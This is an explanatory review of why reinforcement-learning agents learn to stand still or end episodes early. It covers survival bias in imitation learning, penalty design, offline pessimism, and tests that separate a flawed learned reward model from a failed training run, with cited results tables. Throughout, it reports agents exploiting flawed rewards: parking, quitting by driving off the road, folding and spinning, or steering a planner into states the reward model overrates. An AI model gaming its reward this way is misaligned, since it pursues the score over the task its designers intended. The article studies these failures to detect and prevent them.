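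The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times from different random starts, for 500,000 steps each. They tested three published implementations of GAIL, using demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A user who picks a code library may therefore unknowingly pick a bias towards stalling or quitting. The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is, because one that favours survival will score well on any task where success mostly depends on staying alive.

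Results from the preference-based method, an implementation of the approach of Christiano and colleagues, varied widely, with some runs at expert level and others no better than random. Freire and colleagues attribute this to comparing clips of equal length. All clips of a given length have the same true total reward, so the comparisons carry no information and the network keeps the arbitrary rewards it started with. The agent carried on if these were positive and quit if they were negative. The tests are an extreme case, since in most tasks comparisons teach the model which states are better, but even then they don't determine the constant added to every reward, which is left to chance or convention.

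### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the end of an episode instead of assuming it is worth 0. They treat the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and mark it with an extra input to the discriminator. The discriminator can then compare how often the expert and the agent end up there. If the expert finishes the task and the agent delays, the absorbing state gets a high D and a high reward. The return of the last real step becomes its own reward plus the discounted sum of the rewards in the absorbing state. That sum equals γr/(1 − γ), where r is the learned reward of the absorbing state, but using this formula directly made training much less stable.

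Later methods make the same assumption. The IQ-Learn method took the value of absorbing states to be zero, which *LS-IQ* (2023) corrects. Some methods appear to work despite the assumption. *SQIL* (2019) includes experiments on tasks where ending the episode is always bad, such as walking without falling, and on tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing at a target. Assuming a reward of zero after the end had no clear benefit or harm in either kind of task.

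Jena and colleagues tested the learned ending against the neutral formula in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, apart from the time limit. The other three have a wrong way to finish. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode in any case. In DistShift, stepping on lava ends it. Each agent learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations of about ten steps. The table gives success rates in per cent over three training runs with 20 test episodes each:

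| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The always-positive reward failed almost completely, and its episodes always ran to the time limit, as survival bias predicts. The row with D fixed at 0.5 is a control in which the discriminator learned nothing and every step cost the same. An agent that knew nothing about the expert still solved Empty every time, simply because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, the same agent headed for the nearest door, which Jena and colleagues say is red a quarter of the time. (Their text accordingly gives its success rate as 25 per cent, although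 their results table has 38.)

Learning a reward for the end of an episode worked badly in tasks that the agent could end the wrong way. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so if much of the reward comes from being in that state, the agent gains little by choosing the right ending. Jena and colleagues tested their own variant of the method, which trains only on the agent's latest behaviour, so the result may not fully apply to the original.

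The evidence for the neutral formula over log D is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap in GoToDoor is about two test episodes out of 60, and the largest gap, in DistShift, is about seven. Each figure comes from only three trained agents.

The neutral formula also fails badly elsewhere. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations and five training runs for each. A score near 1 means the agent performed about as well as the expert. In three of the tasks, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated body has to run or hop, and a fall ends the episode. On these, −log(1 − D) scored between 1.01 and 1.10, while the neutral formula scored no more than 0.014. Its scores matched those of log D to three decimal places. That would make sense if the neutral reward was negative from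 the start and both agents learned to fall over quickly, as Kostrikov and colleagues had warned.

Two of the other tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, are a natural control because their episodes cannot end early. On both, all eight formulas scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The sign mattered only where the agent could affect the length of the episode.

A positive sign alone was not enough, however. The formula e to the power D, which gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, even one very unlike the expert's, scored about 0 on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang suspects that such a high minimum harms early learning. The success of −log(1 − D) in these tasks is also little evidence that it would work where the agent has to finish something, and the grid-world results suggest that it would not.

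### When penalties outweigh the pay for progress

Penalties on individual actions create the same two incentives, to stand still or to quit. An agent that cannot yet do a task well can keep trying, stand still or end the episode. Suppose the average penalty per step is p while it tries and q while it stands still, and quitting brings a single penalty P. Over a long episode with discount factor γ, the total penalties are p/(1 − γ), q/(1 − γ) and P. The agent learns to stand still if q/(1 − γ) is the smallest total, and to quit if P is the smallest. A penalty for standing still raises q, so it can lead an agent to quit instead.

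A ship simulation and a driving simulation show the two outcomes. Both used hand-written rewards, so they are evidence about penalties in general, not about how often reward models contain them.

Larsen, Teigen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*, trained agents to steer a simulated ship along an 8,000-metre path without hitting land or other vessels, in episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The agents earned reward for speed along the path and lost it for being near obstacles, with a further penalty of 10,000 for a collision. Under the published formula, a ship that stood still on the path, away from obstacles, lost 0.1 per step. The collision penalty therefore equalled the loss from 100,000 steps of standing still, ten times the maximum length of an episode.

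The researchers tried four learning algorithms (PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC) in six environments of increasing difficulty, and trained each agent for 1.5 million steps. All four followed the path when it was clear. With four fixed obstacles on the path, only PPO still reached the goal reliably, and the others completed less than half the route on average. In a sample run, DDPG and SAC stopped when they met an obstacle, and TD3 never left the starting point. All three stayed still until the 10,000 steps ran out, without colliding, and so had almost perfect scores for collision avoidance.

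PPO succeeded under the same reward, so the reward did not force agents to stand still. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the other three algorithms seldom reached the end of the route and so never learned its value. The discount factor may also have contributed. DDPG used a γ of 0.98, at which even a perfect run at full speed is worth less than 50, while a 1 per cent chance of an immediate collision carries an expected penalty of 100. PPO used 0.999, which raises the value of a perfect run into the hundreds and makes the same risk worth taking. The comparison changed the algorithm and the discount factor together, so it cannot separate their effects.

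The researchers then removed the penalty for being near obstacles, cut the collision penalty to 1,000 and penalised lack of progress by up to 1 per step. Idling for 1,000 steps now incurred the same penalty as a collision. In the hardest training environment, DDPG's average progress rose from almost nothing to 84 per cent of the route, and TD3's rose to 90 per cent. Both were still below the 95 per cent that the researchers counted as solving the task.

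In a simulation of a real Norwegian channel full of small islands, PPO did considerably worse with the milder reward than with the old one. The ship's sensor summary could miss small obstacles until they were very close, and the old penalty had compensated by teaching the agent to keep a wide margin. TD3 was still too cautious with the milder reward in another real-world simulation, and never reached the goal, which lay near the coast. The old penalty had made three agents immobile in training but had also protected the fourth, PPO, so a designer cannot assume that removing such a penalty is an improvement.

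In *A Multi-Task Fusion Strategy-Based Decision-Making and Planning Method for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated car for speed, for following the direction of the road and for keeping to the centre of its lane. The episode ended if the car left the road or drove extremely slowly, so it could not park and wait. In one failed training run, the agent quit by driving off the road at the start of every episode. Liu and colleagues explain that crossing lane lines brought negative rewards, while leaving the road had no suitable penalty. By leaving at once, the agent avoided the losses its poor driving would have brought.

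With γ at 0.99, an agent that loses 0.1 per step by driving badly gets a higher return by leaving the road, unless the penalty for leaving is at least 10. A skilled driver would earn positive rewards and have no reason to leave, but an agent that ends every episode at once gets no practice, so it may never become skilled. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum. They report it as a single case from development and report no controlled test of the explanation.

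### Caution at the edge of the data

An agent can also stop because it has learned to avoid the unfamiliar. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data or a simulator and cannot try actions in the real world. Its estimates are unreliable for situations the data do not cover, so designers make it pessimistic by penalising uncertain actions or limiting it to behaviour found in the data.

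This caution resembles survival bias, except that the agent avoids leaving the data rather than ending the episode, and it can help the designer. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers recordings in which the goal is an absorbing state, so runs that reach it stay there for ever and are the longest in the data. An agent that rates leaving the data as worse than anything inside it then has a reason to reach the goal and stay there. This advantage disappears if the recordings stop at the goal. One suggested fix is to extend every episode by at least one step and make the goal the only place where the agent can stay until the last step.

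The outcome is worse when the agent should explore. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* considers a robot that trains offline and then, with its policy fixed, has to collect new data in the real world. The most useful data lie near the boundary of what the simulator models well, where situations are new but the robot can still recover from mistakes. A designer might therefore give the highest reward to states on this boundary and penalise those beyond it. The robot can then end up parking at a single point on the boundary instead of exploring.

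The robot stops at the boundary because no move increases its reward. Turning back lowers the reward, and going further brings the penalty. Moving along the boundary gives no more reward than standing still and risks slipping across. If a boundary state gives a reward of 1 per step, and each move along the boundary has a 5 per cent chance of slipping across and incurring a penalty of 4, a moving robot averages 0.8 per step, compared with 1 for a parked robot.

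The paper's experiment shows the attraction of the boundary more directly than the effect of a penalty. The test world is a square with a patch of high uncertainty, and the comparison agent's reward peaked at the chosen level of uncertainty. The agent went to the boundary and stayed around one part of it. Its small random movements back and forth along the boundary cancelled out, so its average speed in either direction was close to zero.

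### A reward for going round

The proposed remedy pays for movement instead of position. Let U(s) measure the uncertainty in state s, let ∇U be the arrow that points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest, and let Δs be the robot's step. The added reward is

r′ = α(s) ⟨∇U, Δs⟩ + β(s) ⟨W∇U, Δs⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two arrows point in roughly the same direction, negative when they point in roughly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles.

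The first term rewards the robot for approaching the boundary from either side, because its weight α is positive where uncertainty is below the target level, negative where it is above, and zero on the boundary. In the second term, W rotates the arrow by 90 degrees so that it points along the boundary. The weight β is 1 on the boundary and shrinks with distance from it.

A parked robot takes no step, so Δs is zero and both terms are zero. If the arrow has length 1 at the boundary, a step of 0.1 in the favoured direction earns a reward of 0.1, and the same step backwards earns −0.1. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing in total, so the robot has no incentive to park or to move in a small loop.

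The first term alone cannot make moving along the boundary more rewarding than staying parked. It rewards climbing or descending a slope, so it depends only on the heights of the start and the finish, and all points on the boundary have the same height. A lemma in *Escaping Offline Pessimism* shows that such a reward adds up to zero along any path on the boundary, the same total a parked robot gets. The rotational term makes movement more rewarding because a full circuit in the favoured direction earns a positive total.

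The formal guarantee assumes that some policy is known to earn an average rotational reward of v₀ per step while staying on the boundary. This known policy gives up at most η in task reward per step compared with the best policy on the boundary. Any policy that has the best long-run average reward and spends all its time on the boundary must then earn at least v₀ − η per step from the rotational term, so it cannot stand still if η is smaller than v₀. The guarantee no longer applies if standing still at one high-reward spot would earn over v₀ more task reward per step than the known policy.

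The result depends on further assumptions. The designer must have a smooth measure of uncertainty whose slope does not vanish near the boundary. Every policy must settle into a single long-run pattern of visits, whatever state it starts in. There must also be a policy that moves along the boundary without ever leaving it.

The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. In a world without noise, a policy of standing still everywhere has a different long-run pattern for each starting point. Noise can remove that problem, but the random jolts in the paper's test world would knock any robot off an exact line. The theorem is best read as explaining why the reward works in an idealised case, and the evidence that it works in practice comes from the experiment.

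The remedy worked well in that test. Without a task reward, the robot circled the uncertain patch. When it also had a goal to reach, it spent most of each 60-step episode near the boundary and then went to the goal in almost every episode. By the end of training, none of the five runs showed unsafe moves. The robot could observe how much of the episode had passed, which let it circle first and leave in time. The uncertainty was given by a formula, so the test did not include the difficulty of estimating it.

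In two dimensions, the boundary is a curve, and the robot can follow it in only two directions. In higher dimensions, the boundary is a surface and W can take many forms. The researchers warn that the robot may then settle into one narrow orbit and ignore the rest of the surface. Circling is useful here only because the robot's job is to collect data along the boundary. If the robot had to reach a destination, a large enough reward for circling could keep it going round forever.

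## How can one tell a flawed reward model from a failed training run?

In the ship simulation, three algorithms learned to stand still, while a fourth reached the goal under the same reward. Anyone who saw only one of the motionless ships could not tell whether to change the reward or the training. The choice matters because better training fixes a failed run, but if the reward is flawed, it only makes the agent stand still more reliably.

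Designers can use several tests to tell a flawed reward model from a failed training run. They can compare the learned reward the immobile agent receives with what a competent agent receives, repeat the training, try a stronger optimiser and, if they know the intended reward, train on that instead. None of these tests is conclusive alone.

### Comparing the parked agent with a competent one

One test is to compare the parked agent with a reference policy that does the task, which can come from a human operator, a hand-written controller or recorded demonstrations. The designer runs both from the same starting positions and adds up the learned reward each one collects. A higher total for the reference policy suggests that training failed, while a higher total for the parked agent suggests that the reward model is flawed.

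Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the test to three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons, generated from a known true reward. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and a reference set on the true reward. The figures are averages over three training runs:

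| Task | Learned return, agent | Learned return, reference | Success rate, agent | Success rate, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the worse agent collected more learned reward, so poor training cannot explain its failure. The reaching agent, for example, folded its arm and spun very fast. Yet the reward models had correctly predicted 93 to 98 per cent of test comparisons.

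The designer has to score the trained policy and the reference policy with the discount factor used in training. Suppose the learned reward is 0.02 for each step beside a wall and 1 for entering the exit, 14 moves away. Over 64 steps, a cart parked beside a wall collects 1.28 without discounting, more than the reward for the exit. But with γ at 0.95, parking returns about 0.39 and the direct route 0.51, so a cart that parks has failed to learn. The comparison can also mislead if the reference policy is inefficient. A cart that takes 25 moves to reach the exit returns only 0.29, less than the parked cart, although a well-trained agent would still drive to the exit.

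If the reference scores higher than the trained policy, training fell short, but the reward model may still be flawed, because a third policy may score higher than both. In the reaching task, the reward model correctly rated an arm that only folded below one that reached the target. A designer who tested only the folded arm would have approved a reward model that strongly favoured folding and spinning. Designers can invent clips to expose such errors, but they may not think to include a clip of the behaviour that the reward model overrates.

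Training can also fail for reasons other than the learning algorithm. *What Broke & Why* lists faulty data, settings and connections between software packages among the usual causes. A reward that never changes, with no error message, points to a faulty connection. If the training reward rises while performance on the task falls, the reward itself is probably flawed.

The two policies may also earn equal reward, as they do when the reward is zero everywhere, and more training will not help in that case. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses a version of Ng and Russell's remedy that compares the expert with only one weaker policy, such as one that acts at random.

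A designer can make part of this comparison before training an agent, by using the reward model to score a recording of a parked cart and one of a cart that reaches the exit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar check among its eight for reward functions, which tests whether the function gives a higher score to the behaviour that people agree is better. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars, and most failed tests of this kind. Those functions were written by hand, but the check works equally well for learned ones.

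### Repeating the training

An agent may stall in one training run and succeed in the next because chance affects the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries. Researchers therefore repeat the run with different seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices. If some runs stall under a frozen reward model while others complete the task and collect more learned reward, the stalls are probably caused by training rather than by the reward model.

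*The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) examines one of the algorithms that stalled in the ship simulation. In its test task, one tiny step to the left earns the reward and ends the episode. Even with one action in ten chosen at random, about 1 per cent of 10,000 seeds were still failing after 100,000 training steps, and the failed agents always moved right.

DDPG trains a critic network to estimate the value of actions and an actor network to choose actions with high estimated values. Before the agent found any reward, the actor drifted quickly to an extreme action. If it drifted to the right, the critic could settle on a value of zero for every action near the actor's choice, which left the actor with no gradient to learn from. These agents remained stuck even when the researchers gave them experience from an optimal policy. Training them for longer would therefore have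 been a poor test of the reward, but a run with a new seed would almost always have succeeded.

If every seed stalls, the reward may be flawed or the algorithm may fail every time. Mixed results are also ambiguous when each run fits its own reward model, because the models may differ in quality. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) separated variation between reward models from variation between training runs in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models, froze them and trained five new agents on each. If all five agents fail on one model and agents on the other models succeed, that model is probably at fault.

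The study also shows why the performance of the agent trained alongside a reward model is a poor guide to the model's quality. McKinney and colleagues increased that agent's training from one million steps to eight million. Its intended return rose, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. The researchers suspect that the longer-trained agents supplied mostly good clips for comparison, so the reward models learned little about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with. New agents trained on the frozen reward models in Atari failed in the same way.

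### Self-loops under a correct reward

Agents can get stuck in every seed even when the reward is correct. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents on an eight-by-eight board much like the cart's, but without hazards. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent has to reach whichever cell the designer names as the goal. Here it received a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, so it could never gain by staying still.

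A small network estimated the value of each cell for each goal. At every step the agent took whichever of its four actions led to the cell with the highest estimate, except when exploring at random during training. The agent trained for 500 episodes with each of 20 seeds. Dash then switched off exploration and tested every combination of start and goal, with a limit of 16 moves. The longest trip on the board takes 14 moves.

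Without exploration, each cell has exactly one successor for a given goal, so the arrows from cells to their successors form a functional graph. Because the board is finite, every path along the arrows ends in the goal, in another cell that leads to itself, or in a cycle of several cells. The cells whose paths share an endpoint form the basin of that endpoint.

The agent creates a self-loop at a wall if the network assigns that cell a higher value than every neighbour. Correct values would prevent this, since some neighbour is always one move closer to the goal and so worth more. But a small overestimate of the cell's value can keep the agent at the wall for the rest of the episode. In the middle of the board, the same kind of error can make it move back and forth between two cells.

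Comparing returns gives the right answer here, which is that training failed. A stuck agent collects nothing, while a 14-move route returns about 0.88 at the γ of 0.99 that Dash used.

On average, agents reached the goal from 44 per cent of starting positions, with individual seeds ranging from 26 to 67 per cent. Performance during training did little to predict which seeds would do badly. The best seed had succeeded in 39 per cent of its training episodes, and one of the two worst had succeeded in 41 per cent.

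Dash also proposes a quick check called local goal support, the share of the goal's neighbouring cells whose arrows lead into the goal. If it is zero, no path from another cell can enter the goal. In the main setting, Dash predicted that fewer than a quarter of starts would reach the goal if its support was one half or less. This was correct for 92 per cent of the goals with support that low, and they included 93 per cent of all the goals that fewer than a quarter of starts reached. High support does not guarantee success, because distant cells may still lead elsewhere. In 34 cases all four neighbours led into the goal, but on average only 59 per cent of starts reached it.

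Dash repeated the analysis with a larger board, a narrow passage, another learning rule and more practice on goals at the edge. Of the 7,760 graphs from all five settings, 54 per cent had a single trap that captured at least half the cells and more cells than the goal did. Only 17 per cent had at least three-quarters of their cells leading to the goal. This classification is based on basin size, so it does not distinguish agents stuck at a wall from agents going in circles.

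The method works only if the agent acts without randomness and the board is small enough to map completely. The graph also does not show why a trap exists, since a cart that parks because of a flawed reward model produces the same arrows as one that parks because training failed. To find the cause, the designer has to add up the learned reward in the trap and compare it with the reward for reaching the goal.

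### Changing the optimiser or the reward

If every seed stalls, the designer can try a different algorithm or, on a small board, calculate the best policy directly. McKinney and colleagues did the latter, except that their calculation included a small bonus for randomness. Their world had two rooms, and the agent was supposed to stay in the inner one. Under some reward models, the calculated policy earned almost no intended reward. Failed training could not be the cause, because the agent did no trial-and-error learning. The reward models gave spuriously high scores in the outer room, which the labelled clips seldom covered.

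Larger problems rarely allow such a calculation. If an agent trained with a stronger optimiser leaves the parking spot and collects more learned reward, the earlier run had failed to find the best policy. But the new behaviour may exploit a flaw in the reward model, so the designer also has to watch what the agent does. If the new agent stalls as well, the two optimisers may share a weakness.

When the intended reward is known, as it often is in a simulator, the designer can train a second agent on it as a control, using the same algorithm, starting point and amount of training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this control with a simulated robot that had to open the middle of three drawers. One group of agents learned from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images, and another learned from the simulator's measure of completion.

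When the robot was trained with Robometer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. With the simulator's measure, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Each figure comes from five training runs. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

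The reward model's overall accuracy also hid the problem. Before training, the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but this fell to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, when only wrong-drawer failures were counted. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

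If a control agent trained on the intended reward succeeds, that is strong evidence against the learned reward, but a control that stalls is weak evidence either way. Dash's agents and DDPG both failed under correct rewards that came only at the goal. A learned reward that also scores partial progress may be easier to learn from, so an agent can fail on the intended reward and still do well on the learned one.

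### Searching harder against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, changed the optimiser and also ran a control with the true reward. Their robots used a planner to search for good actions instead of training a policy on the learned reward, so there was no policy training run that could fail.

The planner, called MPPI, started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each moment it made 256 random variations of that policy's plan for the next 20 steps, and simulated each one in the true environment. A reward model gave every plan a total score J. The planner then averaged the plans, carried out the first action of the average and began again. The weight of each plan was proportional to

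exp(J / λ).

A lower λ means a harder search. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle when λ is 3 and hard when λ is 0.01. If two plans differ in score by 1, the better plan gets 1.4 times the other's weight in the gentle search and practically all the weight in the hard search.

The main tests used two walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and three tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window. For each walking task, the reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. For the arm tasks, a program produced up to 2,000 comparisons, with deliberate errors. The two researchers also labelled 500 drawer pairs and some plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true ranking. The table gives average true returns over 10 to 20 runs:

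| Task and labels | Imitating policy, no search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

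Hard search lowered the true return in every row. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time. In the control, which used the true reward, the same planner could do the task. In Hopper, however, hard search lowered the return even with the true reward, from 575 to 396. The robot often fell beyond the planner's 20-step horizon, so the reward model can't be the only cause of the lower return there.

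More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task, but it still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319. On the window task, hard search helped at every number of labels. The losses on HalfCheetah and the drawer task persisted when the planner used a learned simulation instead of the true one.

Some of the failures closely resemble parking. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner that the recordings never covered and stayed there. With human labels, it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the drawer handle.

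Bakshi and Bose distinguish these failures by whether the learned return over the whole episode rose or fell. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the learned return rose sharply as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had found states the reward model scored too highly. On the plate, and with human labels, both returns fell. They suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good for the next 20 steps, then replanned before the predicted reward arrived. They present both explanations as interpretations, not proven mechanisms.

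The comparison with a competent policy is unreliable in the cases where both returns fell. Gentle search did the task better than hard search and also collected more learned reward, so the comparison would attribute the failure to the optimiser. But the same hard search worked well with the true reward, so it was errors in the reward model that caused the planner to fail to maximise the learned return.

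### Why accuracy on held-out data gave no warning

Designers usually check a reward model on comparisons they set aside before fitting it. The models in these experiments predicted between 75 and 97 per cent of them correctly. The model fitted to the human drawer labels was the most accurate, but it gave the worst results.

Held-out clips come from the same recordings as the clips used to fit the reward model, whereas the planner chooses among its own proposals. The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 88 per cent, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. For the Hopper model, the correlation was only 0.08 on the recorded data, measured step by step, but 0.66 on the proposals.

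Bakshi and Bose also prove how much damage such errors can do. Let σ be the spread of the model's errors across the proposals, and let the gain be the improvement from weighting the plans by score instead of equally. Then

|true gain − learned gain| ≤ σs,

where s measures how far the planner departs from equal weights. If it averages the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). Averaging the better half of 256 plans gives an s of 1, and choosing only the top plan gives an s of about 16. The same errors can therefore do 16 times as much damage under the hardest search, and held-out accuracy does not measure σ.

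Another problem with the human labels was that the labeller could answer "can't tell", and did so for 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. The other answers matched the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they removed 55 pairs at random, but when they removed the 55 undecided pairs, hard search never opened the drawer. The planner has to choose between similar plans, and the close comparisons contain the information it needs to do so.

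A more relevant check is to take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, rank the two in each pair, and count how many pairs the reward model orders correctly. Bakshi and Bose used this count to limit the strength of the search. The robot then completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run when the rankings were based on the true return. It also did so when the rankings came from human labels, but without any search.

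The check is less reliable when people do the ranking. The labellers called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which made the model look better on the rest than it was. When the same person supplied both the labels and the rankings, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. People also cannot detect errors that the model learned from their own judgements. The evidence comes only from simulated tasks, small networks and the judgements of two of the researchers.

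### A maze and 100 preferences

A reward model may learn very little from a small number of comparisons, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained agents to find a goal in a maze. They fitted one reward model to 100 human preferences between short random runs. It overfitted, learning peculiarities of those examples that did not hold elsewhere, and gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point. The agent trained on it learned only to move down, and in this maze an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is.

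The researchers trained the agent three times and measured it after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Its distance from the goal was 0.969 every time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating or extending the training therefore made no difference, but this result alone does not rule out a systematic failure of the algorithm.

Agents trained on the true reward moved through the maze, ending at an average distance of 0.646. This control had an advantage because the researchers had spent about ten hours tuning the true reward and the training settings together. The true reward also included a penalty for staying in place.

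Another comparison avoids this bias. Ward and colleagues extended the same 100 preferences to similar runs, which produced 4,115 comparisons, and fitted a new reward model. Agents trained on it with the same algorithm ended at an average distance of 0.689 from the goal. Together with the high scores for moving down, this suggests that the first reward model was the cause. However, distance is only a rough measure, since the path through a maze may lead away from the goal for a while.

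With 200 preferences, the original and extended reward models predicted 89.6 and 89.3 per cent of the test comparisons correctly. The agents trained on them ended at average distances of 0.926 and 0.499.

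## How does a minimum-movement filter work?

A minimum-movement filter judges a reward function by whether the agent trained on it moves at least a set amount. The designer needs to know roughly how much movement the task requires, but not the intended reward. This test is much cruder than a comparison of returns, but the maze agent that learned only to move down would probably have failed it because it hardly went anywhere.

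### From a candidate reward to a decision

Suppose a designer has fitted several reward models to the same human comparisons and has to choose one. The filter puts each model through the same steps:

1. Train a policy on the candidate reward function, and repeat the training with several seeds. On a small board, calculate the best policy directly instead.
2. Switch off exploration and run each policy from several starting positions for a fixed number of steps.
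3. Compute a measure of movement for each run. If the episode ends early, count the missing steps as steps without movement.
4. Average the measure over the starting positions, which gives one figure per seed.
5. Compare each figure with a threshold, and reject the candidate if most of the figures fall below it.

Exploration has to be off because random actions can make a parked agent look like it is moving. A cart that takes a random action one time in ten makes about five random attempts to move in 48 steps, and it moves again whenever it returns to its parking spot. Early endings need the special rule because a cart that drives onto a hazard after two moves has never stood still, so its stall fraction, the share of steps without movement, would be zero if the designer counted only those two steps.

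Extra starting positions cannot replace extra seeds, because all runs from one seed use the same policy and share its faults. If training stalls by chance one time in five even under a good reward function, a designer who trains once will reject that function 20 per cent of the time. Training with five seeds and rejecting the function only if most of the five policies stall reduces this to about 6 per cent.

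Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tested reward functions written by a language model. They trained an agent five times on each finished reward function, once with the seed used during the search and four times with new seeds, then ran each trained agent from 128 random starting conditions.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate in *Beyond Scripted Search* that one training run for a robot or an industrial control system takes hours, and that a search through many candidate rewards takes hundreds of hours. Running five seeds per candidate would multiply that by five.

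### Four measures of movement

Let x₀, x₁, …, x_T be the agent's positions over T steps, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two positions. On a grid, d is the number of moves from one cell to the other when no obstacles are in the way. Four simple measures are:

- Path length, the total distance travelled: L = d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(x_{T−1}, x_T).
- Net displacement, the distance between the first and last positions: N = d(x₀, x_T).
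- Distinct states, the number of different positions visited: C = |{x₀, x₁, …, x_T}|.
- Stall fraction, the share of steps that cover no more than a small tolerance ε: S = (number of steps with d(x_{t−1}, x_t) ≤ ε) / T.

On a grid ε can be zero. With a real robot it has to be larger than the error of the position sensor.

The table applies the measures to five ways of spending 48 steps on a grid. Each column heading gives an illustrative threshold.

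| Behaviour | Wanted? | Path length (at least 5) | Net displacement (at least 4) | Distinct cells (at least 6) | Stall fraction (at most 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | No | 0, fails | 0, fails | 1, fails | 100%, fails |
| Swapping between two cells | No | 48, passes | 0, fails | 2, fails | 0%, passes |
| Circling a four-cell loop | No | 48, passes | 0, fails | 4, fails | 0%, passes |
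| Walking 8 cells to the goal and waiting there | Yes | 8, passes | 8, passes | 9, passes | 83%, fails |
| Patrolling twice round a 24-cell loop | Yes | 48, passes | 0, fails | 24, passes | 0%, passes |

Path length excludes only the agent that never moves. The stall fraction also misses both small loops, and it wrongly rejects the agent that reaches its goal and waits. Net displacement excludes all three unwanted behaviours but also rejects the patrol, which ends where it began. Only the count of distinct cells classifies all five behaviours correctly, and it does so with any threshold from 5 to 9. However, it would also pass an agent that wandered pointlessly over the whole board.

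Counting distinct states is harder in continuous space than on a grid, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same position. The designer has to divide the space into cells and choose their size. A robot driving in a circle half a metre wide may stay within one large cell but cross many small ones.

Net displacement depends heavily on when the measurement stops. Suppose the patrol starts in a corner and follows the border of a seven-by-seven square, which has 24 cells. After 36 steps, or one and a half laps, it is in the opposite corner, 12 cells from its start. After 48 steps it is back at its start, so its net displacement is zero. The greatest distance from the start at any time during the run is a more robust measure. It is 1 for the swap, 2 for the small loop, 8 for the walk and 12 for the patrol, so a threshold between 3 and 8 would again sort all five correctly.

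### Setting the threshold

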